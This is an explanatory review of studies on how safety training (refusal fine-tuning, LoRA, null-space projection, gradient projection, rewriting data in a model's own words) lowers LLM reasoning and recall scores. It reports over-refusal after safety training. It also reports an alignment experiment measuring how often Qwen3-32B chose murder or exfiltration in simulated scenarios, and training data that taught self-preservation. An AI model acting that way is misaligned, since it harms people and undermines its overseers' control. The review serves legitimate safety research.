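
In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) expected a low-rank update to do less harm. They trained DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset of one-line refusals that had badly damaged s1.1-32B. They either trained all the weights for five epochs or trained a LoRA adapter for ten.

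They suspected that full training changes far more directions than refusal needs. To check, they measured the stable rank of the weight update:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + ...) / σ₁²

The σ values are the strengths of the update in its independent directions, from largest to smallest. Strengths of 3, 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 3, while strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02, because one direction dominates. In the 14B model, full training produced a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, although earlier research had linked refusal to only one or a few directions.

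Full training made the models safe but clearly less accurate on AIME, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP. The best LoRA versions of the 7B model matched or slightly beat the original on AIME and the two programming tests, and scored slightly lower on GPQA. Their safety score, the share of 310 harmful requests answered safely, was about 0.03 lower than after full training. LoRA made the 14B model as safe as full training did, but with a small, persistent loss in reasoning.

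The paper plots its scores without listing them, so the exact losses are hard to compare with those in other studies. Judging LoRA by its best version also favors LoRA, because the team saved a version after every training pass and had ten LoRA versions to choose from but only five from full training.

These results used rank 4. In a 2026 revision, Xue and Mirzasoleiman concluded that rank 1 was enough. When they raised the rank from 1 to 64 in the 14B model, reasoning scores tended to fall, though they barely fell between ranks 1 and 8. This is evidence against the low-rank interference hypothesis, which predicts the most damage at rank 1, where the change is confined to one direction. Damage at rank 1 would be especially likely because they report a fixed α of 16, which makes the multiplier on the change largest at that rank. Safety also dropped between ranks 4 and 64, but the smaller multiplier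 may have caused that, rather than the rank itself.

The adapter's location also mattered. The feed-forward part of each layer widens the vector with a matrix called the up-projection and later narrows it with the down-projection. Rank-1 adapters on the up-projections alone gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, while adapters on the down-projections alone did noticeably worse. In the 14B model, which has 48 layers, adapting only layers 17 to 32 worked about as well as adapting all of them. Adapting a block of 16 earlier or later layers was clearly worse.

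Some of the damage from full training was over-refusal. The standard version of the programming tests starts each answer with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it made fully trained models write code when they would otherwise often have refused. The line also made reasoning models skip their reasoning traces, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect explains the oddly low programming scores that Jiang's team recorded before safety training, such as R1-7B's 39.0 on HumanEval.

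They also tested whether interference with the original weights causes the loss. Their main measure of overlap compares the update ΔW with the original matrix W:

overlap = |WᵀΔW| / (|W| |ΔW|)

LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights than full updates did in most layers, but the difference was often small. The team then deleted the parts of the LoRA updates along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights and scaled up the rest to restore safety. This improved the balance between safety and reasoning on AIME and GPQA, helped slightly on MBPP, and made it slightly worse on HumanEval. If overlap with those directions were the main cause of the damage, deleting it should have helped more consistently.

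None of these tests measures closed-book recall, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA spares reasoning in particular or the model's abilities in general.

### Why extra rank might do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a theorem about a simplified linear model in which an old task and a new one use directions at right angles to each other. The inputs for the new task contain random noise in every direction that task doesn't use. Training on the new task alone therefore rewards the model for ignoring those directions, including the ones the old task needs. With no limit on rank, training erases the old task completely.

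A LoRA adapter can change only r directions. If the new task needs k of them, training spends the surplus, Δ = r − k, on erasing the strongest directions of the old task. The theorem limits the damage:

loss on the old task ≤ C × Δ / intdim

C is a constant that, in the simplest case, equals the loss from erasing the old task completely. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is roughly the number of directions the old task relies on. If training erases seven directions, a task that relies equally on 100 including those seven loses 7%, while a task that depends almost entirely on one of the seven can lose nearly everything.

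If refusal needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, the surplus is 7. For an old task with an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the loss is then at most (7 / 118.5)C, or about 0.06C. The limit rises to 0.45C for a dimension of 15.5 and to 5.8C for a dimension of 1.2. The last limit gives no protection because it is more than the loss from complete erasure. At rank 1 there is no surplus, so the limit is zero.

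If reasoning relies on more directions than simpler skills do, it should tolerate a low-rank update better, which is the opposite of what the low-rank interference hypothesis predicts. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman assumed that reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension and didn't measure it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a task with a low dimension may still be unharmed.

Knowing that a change is confined to a few directions isn't enough to tell whether recall or reasoning is more fragile. A model's knowledge of thousands of unrelated facts may use more directions than its arithmetic does, in which case recall would be better protected than reasoning.

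In another of their tests, LoRA didn't prevent the loss of instruction following. This fits the theorem if instruction following relies on few directions. A simpler possible explanation is that refusal training teaches a model not to do what the user asks, which could harm instruction following however many directions it relies on.

### When LoRA doesn't help

LoRA can also preserve reasoning because it hardly changes the model. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. They used both the original examples and versions that the model had rewritten. The last column shows the average rate of safe answers over three tests.

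| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| All weights, original examples | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 99.5 |
| All weights, rewritten examples | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| QLoRA, original examples | 78.8 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| QLoRA, rewritten examples | 80.8 | 82.9 | 28.2 | 98.7 |

With the original examples, QLoRA preserved reasoning but made the model no safer. Its GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and safety scores match the untrained model's to the first decimal place, so the adapter probably had almost no effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got safe models from LoRA and DirectRefusal with a learning rate five times as high.

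Rewriting the examples raised the MATH-500 score by 55 points even when training adjusted all the weights. Much of the original damage therefore came from the examples, and Xie's team could undo it without restricting the update to a few directions.

LoRA did worse than full training in an experiment reported in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate refusals written by GPT-4o mini, and in some runs followed this with DPO. SimpleQA measures closed-book recall, IFEval measures instruction following, and StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreak prompts.

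| Training | SimpleQA | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 34.18 | 73.50 | 64.33 | 44.83 |
| Imitation, all weights | 0.79 | 34.18 | 72.00 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
| Imitation, LoRA | 0.67 | 32.83 | 71.50 | 51.39 | 95.54 |
| Imitation and DPO, all weights | 0.53 | 30.98 | 72.14 | 51.94 | 95.53 |
| Imitation and DPO, LoRA | 0.00 | 21.04 | 64.79 | 29.39 | 100.00 |

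With imitation alone, LoRA lowered the model's SimpleQA score by 80%. After correction for guessing, the model's score fell 15% on GPQA, or fewer than three questions, and 4% on MMLU. If GPQA measures reasoning, recall fell more than reasoning, which is the reverse of the claimed pattern. However, SimpleQA scores were very low from the start because the test covers obscure facts that small models seldom recall.

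Refusals could explain much of the recall loss. After imitation and DPO with LoRA, the model resisted every jailbreak prompt, answered no SimpleQA question correctly, and scored below chance on GPQA. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 10.27 on GPQA after the same training, so it must often have given no usable answer.

The two studies may rank LoRA differently because they used different learning rates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 0.00005 for both full training and LoRA. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a rate 50 times lower for full training (0.000001) and twice as high for LoRA (0.0001). A low rank limits the number of directions in which training can move the weights, but not how far it moves them.

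The problem isn't limited to refusals, since LoRA training on another model's ordinary chat answers has also lowered mathematics scores.

### Keeping updates away from general abilities

LoRA confines the change to a few directions that are learned during training. Projection methods instead block certain directions and allow all the others, similar to Young's geometry, in which the aim is a safety shift at right angles to an ability.

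Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed such a method, NSPO, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It starts by running 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and programming examples through the model. At each weight matrix W, it collects the incoming activations in a matrix K, and it then allows only updates Δ for which

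ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK

NSPO removes the part of a weight update that would change a layer's output on a sample of activations. For example, if every activation in the sample has the form (x, 0), NSPO turns an update row of (5, 3) into (0, 3), which has no effect on any of them. AlphaSteer relies on a similar condition when it steers activations.

Real activations usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so NSPO allows changes in directions where the sample's activations extend very little. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers text outside the sample only if that text produces similar activations.

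Niu and colleagues combined this projection with reinforcement learning that rewards only safe answers. For comparison, they also ran two existing safety methods, SafeRLHF and W-DOOR. SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level questions, and OlympiadBench of very hard competition problems.

| Model and method | MMLU | SuperGPQA | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
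| Llama-3-8B, before | 63.79 | 23.18 | 75.44 | 27.55 | 5.70 | 13.37 |
| NSPO | 63.64 | 22.47 | 76.42 | 27.10 | 5.00 | 13.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 71.71 | 27.72 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 37.80 | 24.07 |
| NSPO | 71.74 | 27.68 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 39.00 | 24.05 |
| SafeRLHF | 70.77 | 18.67 | 75.28 | 44.63 | 22.22 | 21.84 |
| W-DOOR | 70.25 | 18.58 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 15.15 | 22.23 |

NSPO cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 7.5% to 0.2% in Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% in Qwen, with almost no loss in mathematics or programming. Llama's OlympiadBench score fell by 12%, but from a very low starting point. The largest drop in points was Llama's on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, from 96.15 to 93.23. The GSM8K results are weaker evidence than the others because the protected sample included problems from that dataset.

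W-DOOR's results are some of the strongest evidence that safety modifications hurt reasoning more than knowledge. Qwen lost 3% of its MMLU score (corrected for guessing), 29% of its GSM8K score and half of its MATH score. SafeRLHF caused a similar gap, with losses of 2% on MMLU and 40% on MATH, but it also made the model less safe on HarmBench, raising the success rate of attacks from 13.8% to 32.3%.

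However, the contrast with knowledge depends on using MMLU to measure knowledge. Niu and colleagues also count SuperGPQA as a knowledge test, and Qwen lost a third of its SuperGPQA score with both methods. Most SuperGPQA questions have about ten options, so correcting for guessing raises the loss to roughly half, as large as W-DOOR's loss on MATH. Like GPQA, though, SuperGPQA tests both recall and reasoning, because some of its questions require calculation. Programming held up much better than mathematics, with LiveCodeBench scores falling by less than 10%.

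Training on a mixture of safety and general data can also avoid these losses without projection. BFPO, which takes this approach, left Qwen with 83.85 on GSM8K and 74.55 on MATH. But Qwen's HarmBench attack success rate was still 11.3% after BFPO, compared with 0.5% after NSPO.

Protecting more directions leaves fewer for safety training to change. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 examples to 2,000, general abilities held up better but safety got worse. They also plotted the weights in two dimensions before and after training, and NSPO seemed to have moved them farther than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Such a plot can distort distances, but if it is roughly right, the direction of an update matters more than its size.

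### Protecting recall with mathematics problems

OGPSA, designed by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, blocks far fewer directions. It calculates the gradient of the model's error on a small set of ordinary examples, which gives the direction in which that error rises fastest. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along this direction. SAVeR² makes the same correction only when the safety update would harm reasoning, while OGPSA makes it even when the update would help. As with SAVeR², the protection holds only for small steps and the chosen examples.

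OGPSA usually blocks two directions out of billions. One comes from 200 examples of helpful answers and the other from 200 examples of correct factual answers. OGPSA recalculates both directions as the weights change, every 30 steps in imitation training and every five in DPO. The table shows how the choice of examples affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after imitation training.

| Examples used for protection | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
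|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 72.00 | 57.30 | 90.48 |
| Helpful answers | 1.16 | 73.36 | 58.04 | 91.60 |
| Factual answers | 3.70 | 73.14 | 62.85 | 86.09 |
| Both | 3.61 | 73.21 | 63.03 | 87.43 |
| Both, never recalculated | 1.02 | 73.29 | 58.04 | 89.04 |
| GSM8K problems | 3.44 | 73.07 | 60.63 | 91.23 |

In the last row, the team replaced both sets with 200 GSM8K problems, and the SimpleQA score stayed at 3.44, slightly above the original model's 3.33. A single direction calculated from grade-school arithmetic can't contain the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Refusal training had probably left those facts in the model but made it less willing to answer questions. Protecting its habit of answering mathematics problems seems to have kept it answering trivia questions too.

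This would also explain how refusal training can greatly lower recall scores without removing knowledge, as Son's team found with Gemma on TriviaQA. Sun, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models declined to answer SimpleQA questions, so the explanation is untested in their experiments.

OGPSA made much less difference to mathematics. With the helpful and factual examples, the GSM8K score after imitation training was 90.83, compared with 89.61 without protection. The AIME 2024 score was 9.22, compared with 8.82 without protection, and rose to 10.98 when the protected direction came from GSM8K problems. The team gives no mathematics scores from before safety training, so we can't calculate the safety tax. But if ordinary refusal training had badly damaged mathematics, protecting a direction from mathematics problems should have raised the scores more.

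### Freezing individual weights

A third approach protects individual weights. Xie and colleagues describe RPSA, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning and trains the rest to be safe. It ranks the weights by the diagonal of the Fisher information, which for each weight is

importance = average of (gradient)²

The gradient measures how the log-probability of the model's output on reasoning text responds to a small change in a weight. If a weight has gradients of 3 and −3 on two texts, they average to zero, but its importance, the average of their squares, is 9, so RPSA treats the weight as critical. Because squaring discards the sign, RPSA freezes such a weight even if the safety update would have moved it in a direction that helps reasoning.

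RPSA freezes weights selected for their importance to reasoning, whereas Qi's team trained only the 1% of weights most important for refusal and kept GSM8K and MMLU scores close to the original. But a weight can matter for both reasoning and recall. If freezing the weights that RPSA selects preserved TriviaQA and GSM8K scores equally well, those weights would be important for the model's abilities in general rather than for reasoning in particular.

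## Is reasoning ability lost, or only the model's usual way of reasoning?

Much of the reasoning ability that goes missing after imitation training often seems to still be in the model. In several experiments, a little training on the model's own earlier answers to general requests restored most of its mathematics or science score, although those answers taught it little about either subject. One explanation is that imitating another model's text pushes a model into an unfamiliar reasoning style that it uses badly, which would harm long worked solutions but spare one-word answers. This explanation fits imitation training best and does little to explain the damage from unlearning.

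### Training on another model's chat answers

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments unrelated to safety. In 2026, researchers collected a "teacher" model's ordinary answers to general requests from the Alpaca dataset. They then trained a LoRA adapter on a different "student" chat model to imitate those answers. The students included Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Each student then answered 200 problems from each of four tests: MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems.

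The students mostly kept their MMLU and IFEval scores. On MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, some did much worse and others barely changed, depending on the student-teacher pairing. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

This result resembles the claimed pattern, even though the training included no refusals and no forget set. It doesn't compare reasoning with pure recall, because the group ran no closed-book test and MMLU also differs from the mathematics tests in format. The model answered each MMLU question with a single token. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so only the large losses are meaningful.

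### Four explanations for the loss

Imitating a weaker model doesn't fully explain why students do worse, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Weaker teachers did tend to cause larger losses, but a line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. The Llama models account for most of the trend between teacher weakness and loss, and without them the correlation was only 0.389.

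Surprising text does not seem to explain much of the loss. Fitting high-perplexity answers might change the weights a lot, but the perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the loss. The group also trained students on the teacher's lists of three-digit numbers, which had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

That result rules out less than it seems to, because perplexity combines two quantities. On a logarithmic scale,

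student's prediction error = unpredictability of the text + mismatch between student and teacher

A list of arbitrary numbers is hard to predict even for the model that wrote it. Its perplexity can therefore be high even when the mismatch is small, and mismatch may still cause the damage.

The group also tested whether training instead acts like random noise in the weights, which should lower scores whatever the prompt. They trained students on a mixture in which half the examples were labelled "mode A" and had the student's own answers, and half were labelled "mode B" and had the teacher's. The trained students did worse on mathematics when the system prompt specified mode B, but not when it specified mode A. They could still solve the problems with the same weights, so the training hadn't simply scrambled them.

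The group's preferred explanation is that the model is reasoning in an unfamiliar style. A model's reasoning style is the phrases, notation, order of steps and checks it habitually uses. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, but they stopped after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses either in chat. Developers train each model to reason in its own style, so a student model trained on another model's answers may never have learned to solve hard problems in that model's style.

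Several smaller experiments support this:

- When the group began a trained Qwen model's solution with text from the original Qwen, its score rose much faster than a Llama model's did with the same help. The opening text seems to have returned Qwen to its old habits, and not just supplied some correct steps.
- Two Qwen3 reasoning models learned the teacher's answers with their reasoning traces switched off. With the traces switched back on for the tests, they lost less than models that had no separate trace to protect.
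- Putting ten examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, and removing them afterwards, reduced the loss in two large models. It helped much less in Llama-70B and Qwen-4B.

The group considers each piece of evidence weak by itself. Student models trained on their own answers written in pirate talk lost almost no performance, except on IFEval, which penalises some of the resulting quirks. If style is the cause, the model's problem-solving habits must matter rather than its tone.

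### How much comes back?

The group's strongest evidence was the students' recovery. After training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers had lowered the students' scores, the group briefly trained them on general chat answers that the students themselves had written before that training. This usually restored their original performance quickly. The students could hardly have learned Olympiad mathematics from scratch from chat answers about other subjects. By contrast, the models with missing layers in Shrestha's experiments regained only part of their GSM8K scores, even after training on worked GSM8K solutions.

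Other attempts at recovery were less successful. With up to 64 tries at each Olympiad problem, the gap between the original and the trained Qwen-30B narrowed but didn't close. The narrowing is weak evidence that the ability survived, because a model whose chance of solving a problem fell from 50% to 10% per try would still solve it at least once in 64 tries 99.9% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that the trained model had become very unlikely to solve some problems. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems raised some students' scores but wasn't consistently effective.

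LoRA might also produce unusually shallow damage, so the group repeated some experiments with all the weights trainable. The Qwen students behaved as before, losing ability only in mode B and recovering fully. Llama-70B lost ability in both modes and didn't recover completely. Its teacher was the smaller Llama-8B, and the group suspects that the two models' answers were too similar for Llama-70B to keep the modes separate, though it is unclear why that would matter only when all the weights change.

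### The same effect in alignment training

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested the idea on training that does count as a safety modification. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 reasoning traces and answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of request. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, which they measured by averaging how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out of a system) in simulated scenarios.

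| Training data | GPQA | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | about 40–46 |
| Claude's examples | 48.0 | about 2–3 |
| Claude's examples, ignoring the 5% most surprising tokens | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| Similar examples written by Qwen itself | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's own general answers | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude's examples, then Qwen's own general answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |

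Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, about 23% of the total, almost eliminated the loss. But when Claude Sonnet answered the same requests instead, the model scored only 38.9 on GPQA, compared with 71.7 in the matching run with Qwen's answers. More training on general requests therefore wasn't enough, which is good evidence for the style explanation.

Training on Qwen's answers afterwards also restored the GPQA score, but it returned the misbehaviour rate to roughly its original level. A developer who repairs a model this way could therefore undo the safety training along with the safety tax. This result also makes the recovery experiments harder to interpret, because training on old answers may just reverse the earlier training.

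Some results fit this explanation less well. Qwen lost about 9 points even when it wrote the safety examples itself, so training on text it didn't write can't be the whole cause. Ignoring the most surprising 5% of tokens recovered most of the drop, which suggests that surprising tokens matter more than the chat experiments indicated.

Part of the lost score came from unfinished answers. In a run that trained all the weights, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the questions, down from 98%, and scored 50.5, so about 71% of its finished answers were right. The original model's overall score was close to that, but the questions the trained model finished were the easier ones, and the original model did better on them. A longer limit on answers wouldn't have helped, because the trained models answered quickly when they answered at all.

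De la Fuente and Conmy also compared teacher models by having each one rewrite the same training examples for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The examples taught a concern for animal welfare or a wish for self-preservation, so this experiment didn't test safety training. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73 to 74 on GPQA before training. After training on rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a related model, it scored 67.5 and 69.4, almost the same as after training on its own rewrites. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 57 to 60.

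On 400 MMLU questions, it made no clear difference who wrote the training examples. That fits the style explanation, but the MATH results don't. All the adapters in the animal-welfare experiment lowered MATH scores by similar amounts, whoever had written the examples. If an unfamiliar reasoning style were the main problem, its effect should have been clearest in long mathematics solutions.

### Rewriting safety examples in the model's own words

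Xie and colleagues tested the explanation on refusal data. They had the model to be trained rewrite each reasoning trace and answer in its own words, a method called distribution-grounded refinement. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or discussed the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. The requests and the decisions to refuse stayed the same.

The table gives results for s1.1-7B with all its weights trained. Reasoning accuracy is the average over GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. R1-ACT is a safety dataset in which each trace first states whether the request is harmful.

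| Dataset | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting prevented about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, over half of the loss from R1-ACT, and a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. In s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text. The rewritten text was somewhat less effective against jailbreaks. On one jailbreak test, the rate of safe answers was 82.0%, compared with 91.6% for the original text.

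In another experiment, Xie's team kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. The team also found that the trained models were more accurate when their MATH-500 solutions more closely resembled the original model's. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that stops solving problems will also stop writing solutions like its old ones.

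Repetition in DirectRefusal's traces may have caused more of the damage than their brevity. One-line traces could teach a model to think briefly about everything, but the rewritten examples are evidence against that explanation. The rewritten trace that Xie's team gives, "For safety, I must not answer this question", is only two words longer than the original. A model asked to rewrite the same sentence 1,000 times will probably vary the wording, which would make the traces less repetitive.

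The gain on STAR-1 may be small because of how the traces are written. The original traces already sound like a reasoning model, beginning with phrases such as "Okay, so the user is asking". The rewritten trace in the published example is a short summary with headings for the safety decision and the response plan, and a model doesn't necessarily summarize reasoning in the same style as it reasons.

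The scores may be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model in the comparison, scored only 19.2 on MATH-500, while Niu's team measured 74.80 on the related MATH test for a Qwen2.5-7B model. The scoring may have missed many correct answers, or the 5,000-token limit may have cut them off. If so, some of the apparent loss and recovery was a change in the format or length of the answers, not in reasoning ability.

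*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds support for training a model on examples it wrote itself. The paper reports that reasoning models often recognise a harmful request and then reason their way into answering it. Its method has the model rewrite only the later part of its trace, where that happens, and then trains the model on the result. The next table compares Qwen3-32B trained with this method and with STAR-1, whose traces come from DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows the average success rate across several kinds of attack.

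| Training | GPQA | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.66 | 81.67 | 97.6 | 39.81 |
| STAR-1 | 54.55 | 72.92 | 85.2 | 14.88 |
| Model's own rewritten traces | 62.38 | 82.08 | 97.6 | 6.13 |

The self-written examples reduce reasoning performance less, even though the method started from 15,000 harmful requests, compared with 1,000 in STAR-1. But in Qwen3-8B, the method lowered the MATH-500 score from 97.6 to 92.6, while STAR-1 lowered it to 96.4.

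It is less certain that safety data harms reasoning less when it comes from a related model. SafeChain's traces come from a DeepSeek model, and the dataset did little harm to DeepSeek models in Jiang's experiments. In Mao's experiments, it lowered Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 score from 97.6 to 86.4, but Qwen3-8B's only from 97.6 to 95.2, so traces from an unrelated model don't always cause a large loss.

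### Shorter traces and missing traces

Safety training can shorten a model's reasoning without making the model less accurate. In Mao's experiments, STAR-1 cut the length of Qwen3-8B's responses to GPQA questions by about half, while accuracy stayed at 57.33%. Its AIME score did fall, from 77.50 to 71.25. Some of the original text was evidently unnecessary on GPQA, although Ghosal's team had found that forcibly shortening reasoning traces lowered accuracy on MathVista.

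Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models on about 1,000 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. They compared training on refusals with short reasoning traces from GPT-4o to training on refusals with an empty trace followed by a fixed apology.

| Model | MATH-500 before | Short traces | Empty traces | LiveCodeBench before | Short traces | Empty traces |
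|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 93.0 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-32B | 92.2 | 91.8 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 |

The short traces differed from the way all four models usually reason, yet training on them mostly caused only small losses in reasoning. It also cut the average success rate of attacks from more than 50% in every model to between 1.3% and 12.7%. An unfamiliar style is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. The 7B model's reasoning scores stayed close to the original even when Zhang's team left out the 100 harmless examples, so those examples were probably not what protected its reasoning.

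The effects of empty traces varied by model and test. The 32B model lost 43% of its MATH-500 score and nothing on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-14B lost 59% of its LiveCodeBench score and 2% of its MATH-500 score. General damage to reasoning should have lowered both scores in both models. More likely, each model had learned to skip its trace and did so in response to the wording of only one of the two tests.

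Skipped reasoning traces are easy to measure. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured them after training unrelated to safety. They trained four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning trace. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It answered 80% of all the problems correctly, but 98% of those for which it wrote a complete trace.

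These figures allow an estimate of its accuracy without a trace:

0.80 = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × accuracy without a trace

The answer is about 53%. The model may have written traces for the easier problems, which would exaggerate the contrast, but most of its ability to solve GSM8K problems was intact.

Small details of the training format had large effects. A DeepSeek Llama-8B model still wrote complete traces on 58% of GSM8K problems when the chemistry examples had no trace markers, and on 100% when they contained an empty trace. Qwen3-8B did better without the markers. Twist and colleagues also tried keeping the empty trace in the examples but excluding it from the training loss, so that the model wasn't trained to leave its traces empty. This kept most of Qwen3-8B's traces intact on GSM8K. It worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which tended to start traces without finishing them.

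### Distance from the original model

The style explanation may be a special case of a more general rule, that models forget more the further training moves their outputs from what they would have written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, report that forgetting depends on this distance, measured on the new task as a KL divergence:

divergence = sum over possible outputs of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

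Suppose a model answers a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses in its own words 19% of the time, and gives a particular stock refusal 1% of the time. Training it always to refuse in its own words gives a divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.19), or about 1.7, while training it always to give the stock refusal gives ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, even though the two resulting models are equally safe on that request.

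Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the model already produces, so Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it tends to find solutions closer to the original model, while imitation can end up arbitrarily far from it. This would explain why reinforcement learning with safety rewards reduced mathematical ability so little in the SAVeR² experiments, and why rewriting DirectRefusal helped.

The learning rate also affects how much training changes a model, regardless of who wrote the examples. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower rate substantially reduces the loss of general capabilities from training on a specialised subject. In Zhang's experiments, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance, and higher rates markedly lowered reasoning scores. Xie's team used a rate ten times as high for full training. That higher rate, rather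 than the style of the examples, may explain some of the difference between their large losses and Zhang's small ones.

### Where the explanation applies

A change in reasoning habits should lower mathematics scores more than recall scores because habits only matter when the model writes out its reasoning. If a model starts skipping its trace on some questions, then

points lost = increase in skipped traces × (accuracy with a trace − accuracy without)

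By the GSM8K estimates, skipping 40% of traces lowers the score by 0.40 × (98 − 53), or 18 points. If a trace adds only 2 points on trivia questions, the same change lowers that score by 0.8 points. When the evaluator reads MMLU answers from a single token, the model writes no trace, so the loss should be close to zero. If this explanation is right, MMLU scores should fall further when the model has to reason in writing before it chooses an option.

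An unfamiliar reasoning style can't explain low scores on questions that need no written reasoning. It wouldn't account for the MMLU losses in Sun's experiments if the models answered without writing out their reasoning. Gemma's lower TriviaQA score after refusal training came mostly from refusals.

This explanation also mostly doesn't apply to unlearning. Neither RMU nor NPO trains a model to imitate another writer, yet NPO drove a reasoning model's scores to zero. In Wang's experiments, adding DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces to the retain set did protect reasoning, much as Qwen's own answers did in alignment training. But the traces were there throughout the unlearning, so they may have prevented real damage instead of preserving a habit. Briefly training a collapsed model on chat answers it wrote before the collapse would help to distinguish the two. If its mathematics scores recovered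 quickly, that would suggest the ability had survived. A slow or partial recovery, like that of the pruned models, would suggest the ability had been damaged.

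## How should a model be tested after a safety modification?

To compare losses in reasoning and recall, developers need to test both in the same answer format, before and after the modification. They also need enough questions and repeated runs to tell a real change from noise, and should count refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Most experiments on the safety tax did only some of this, and each omission can create a false gap between reasoning and recall in the results or hide a real one.

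### Points, shares and guessing

As with InstructGPT, which test shows the largest loss depends on how the loss is measured. The table gives three measures of what s1.1-32B lost when Huang and colleagues trained it on the one-line refusals in DirectRefusal.

| Test | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost | Share lost, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 42.8 | 47% | 47% |
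| AIME 2024 | 40.00 | 13.33 | 26.7 | 67% | 67% |
| GPQA | 58.59 | 35.35 | 23.2 | 40% | 69% |

MATH-500 lost the most points and GPQA the fewest. After correction for guessing, GPQA has the largest loss and MATH-500 the smallest.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and the chance level is c, then

score = k + (1 − k)c

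k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

GPQA questions have four options, so the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 45% to 14%. Guessing has little effect on AIME or MATH-500 scores.

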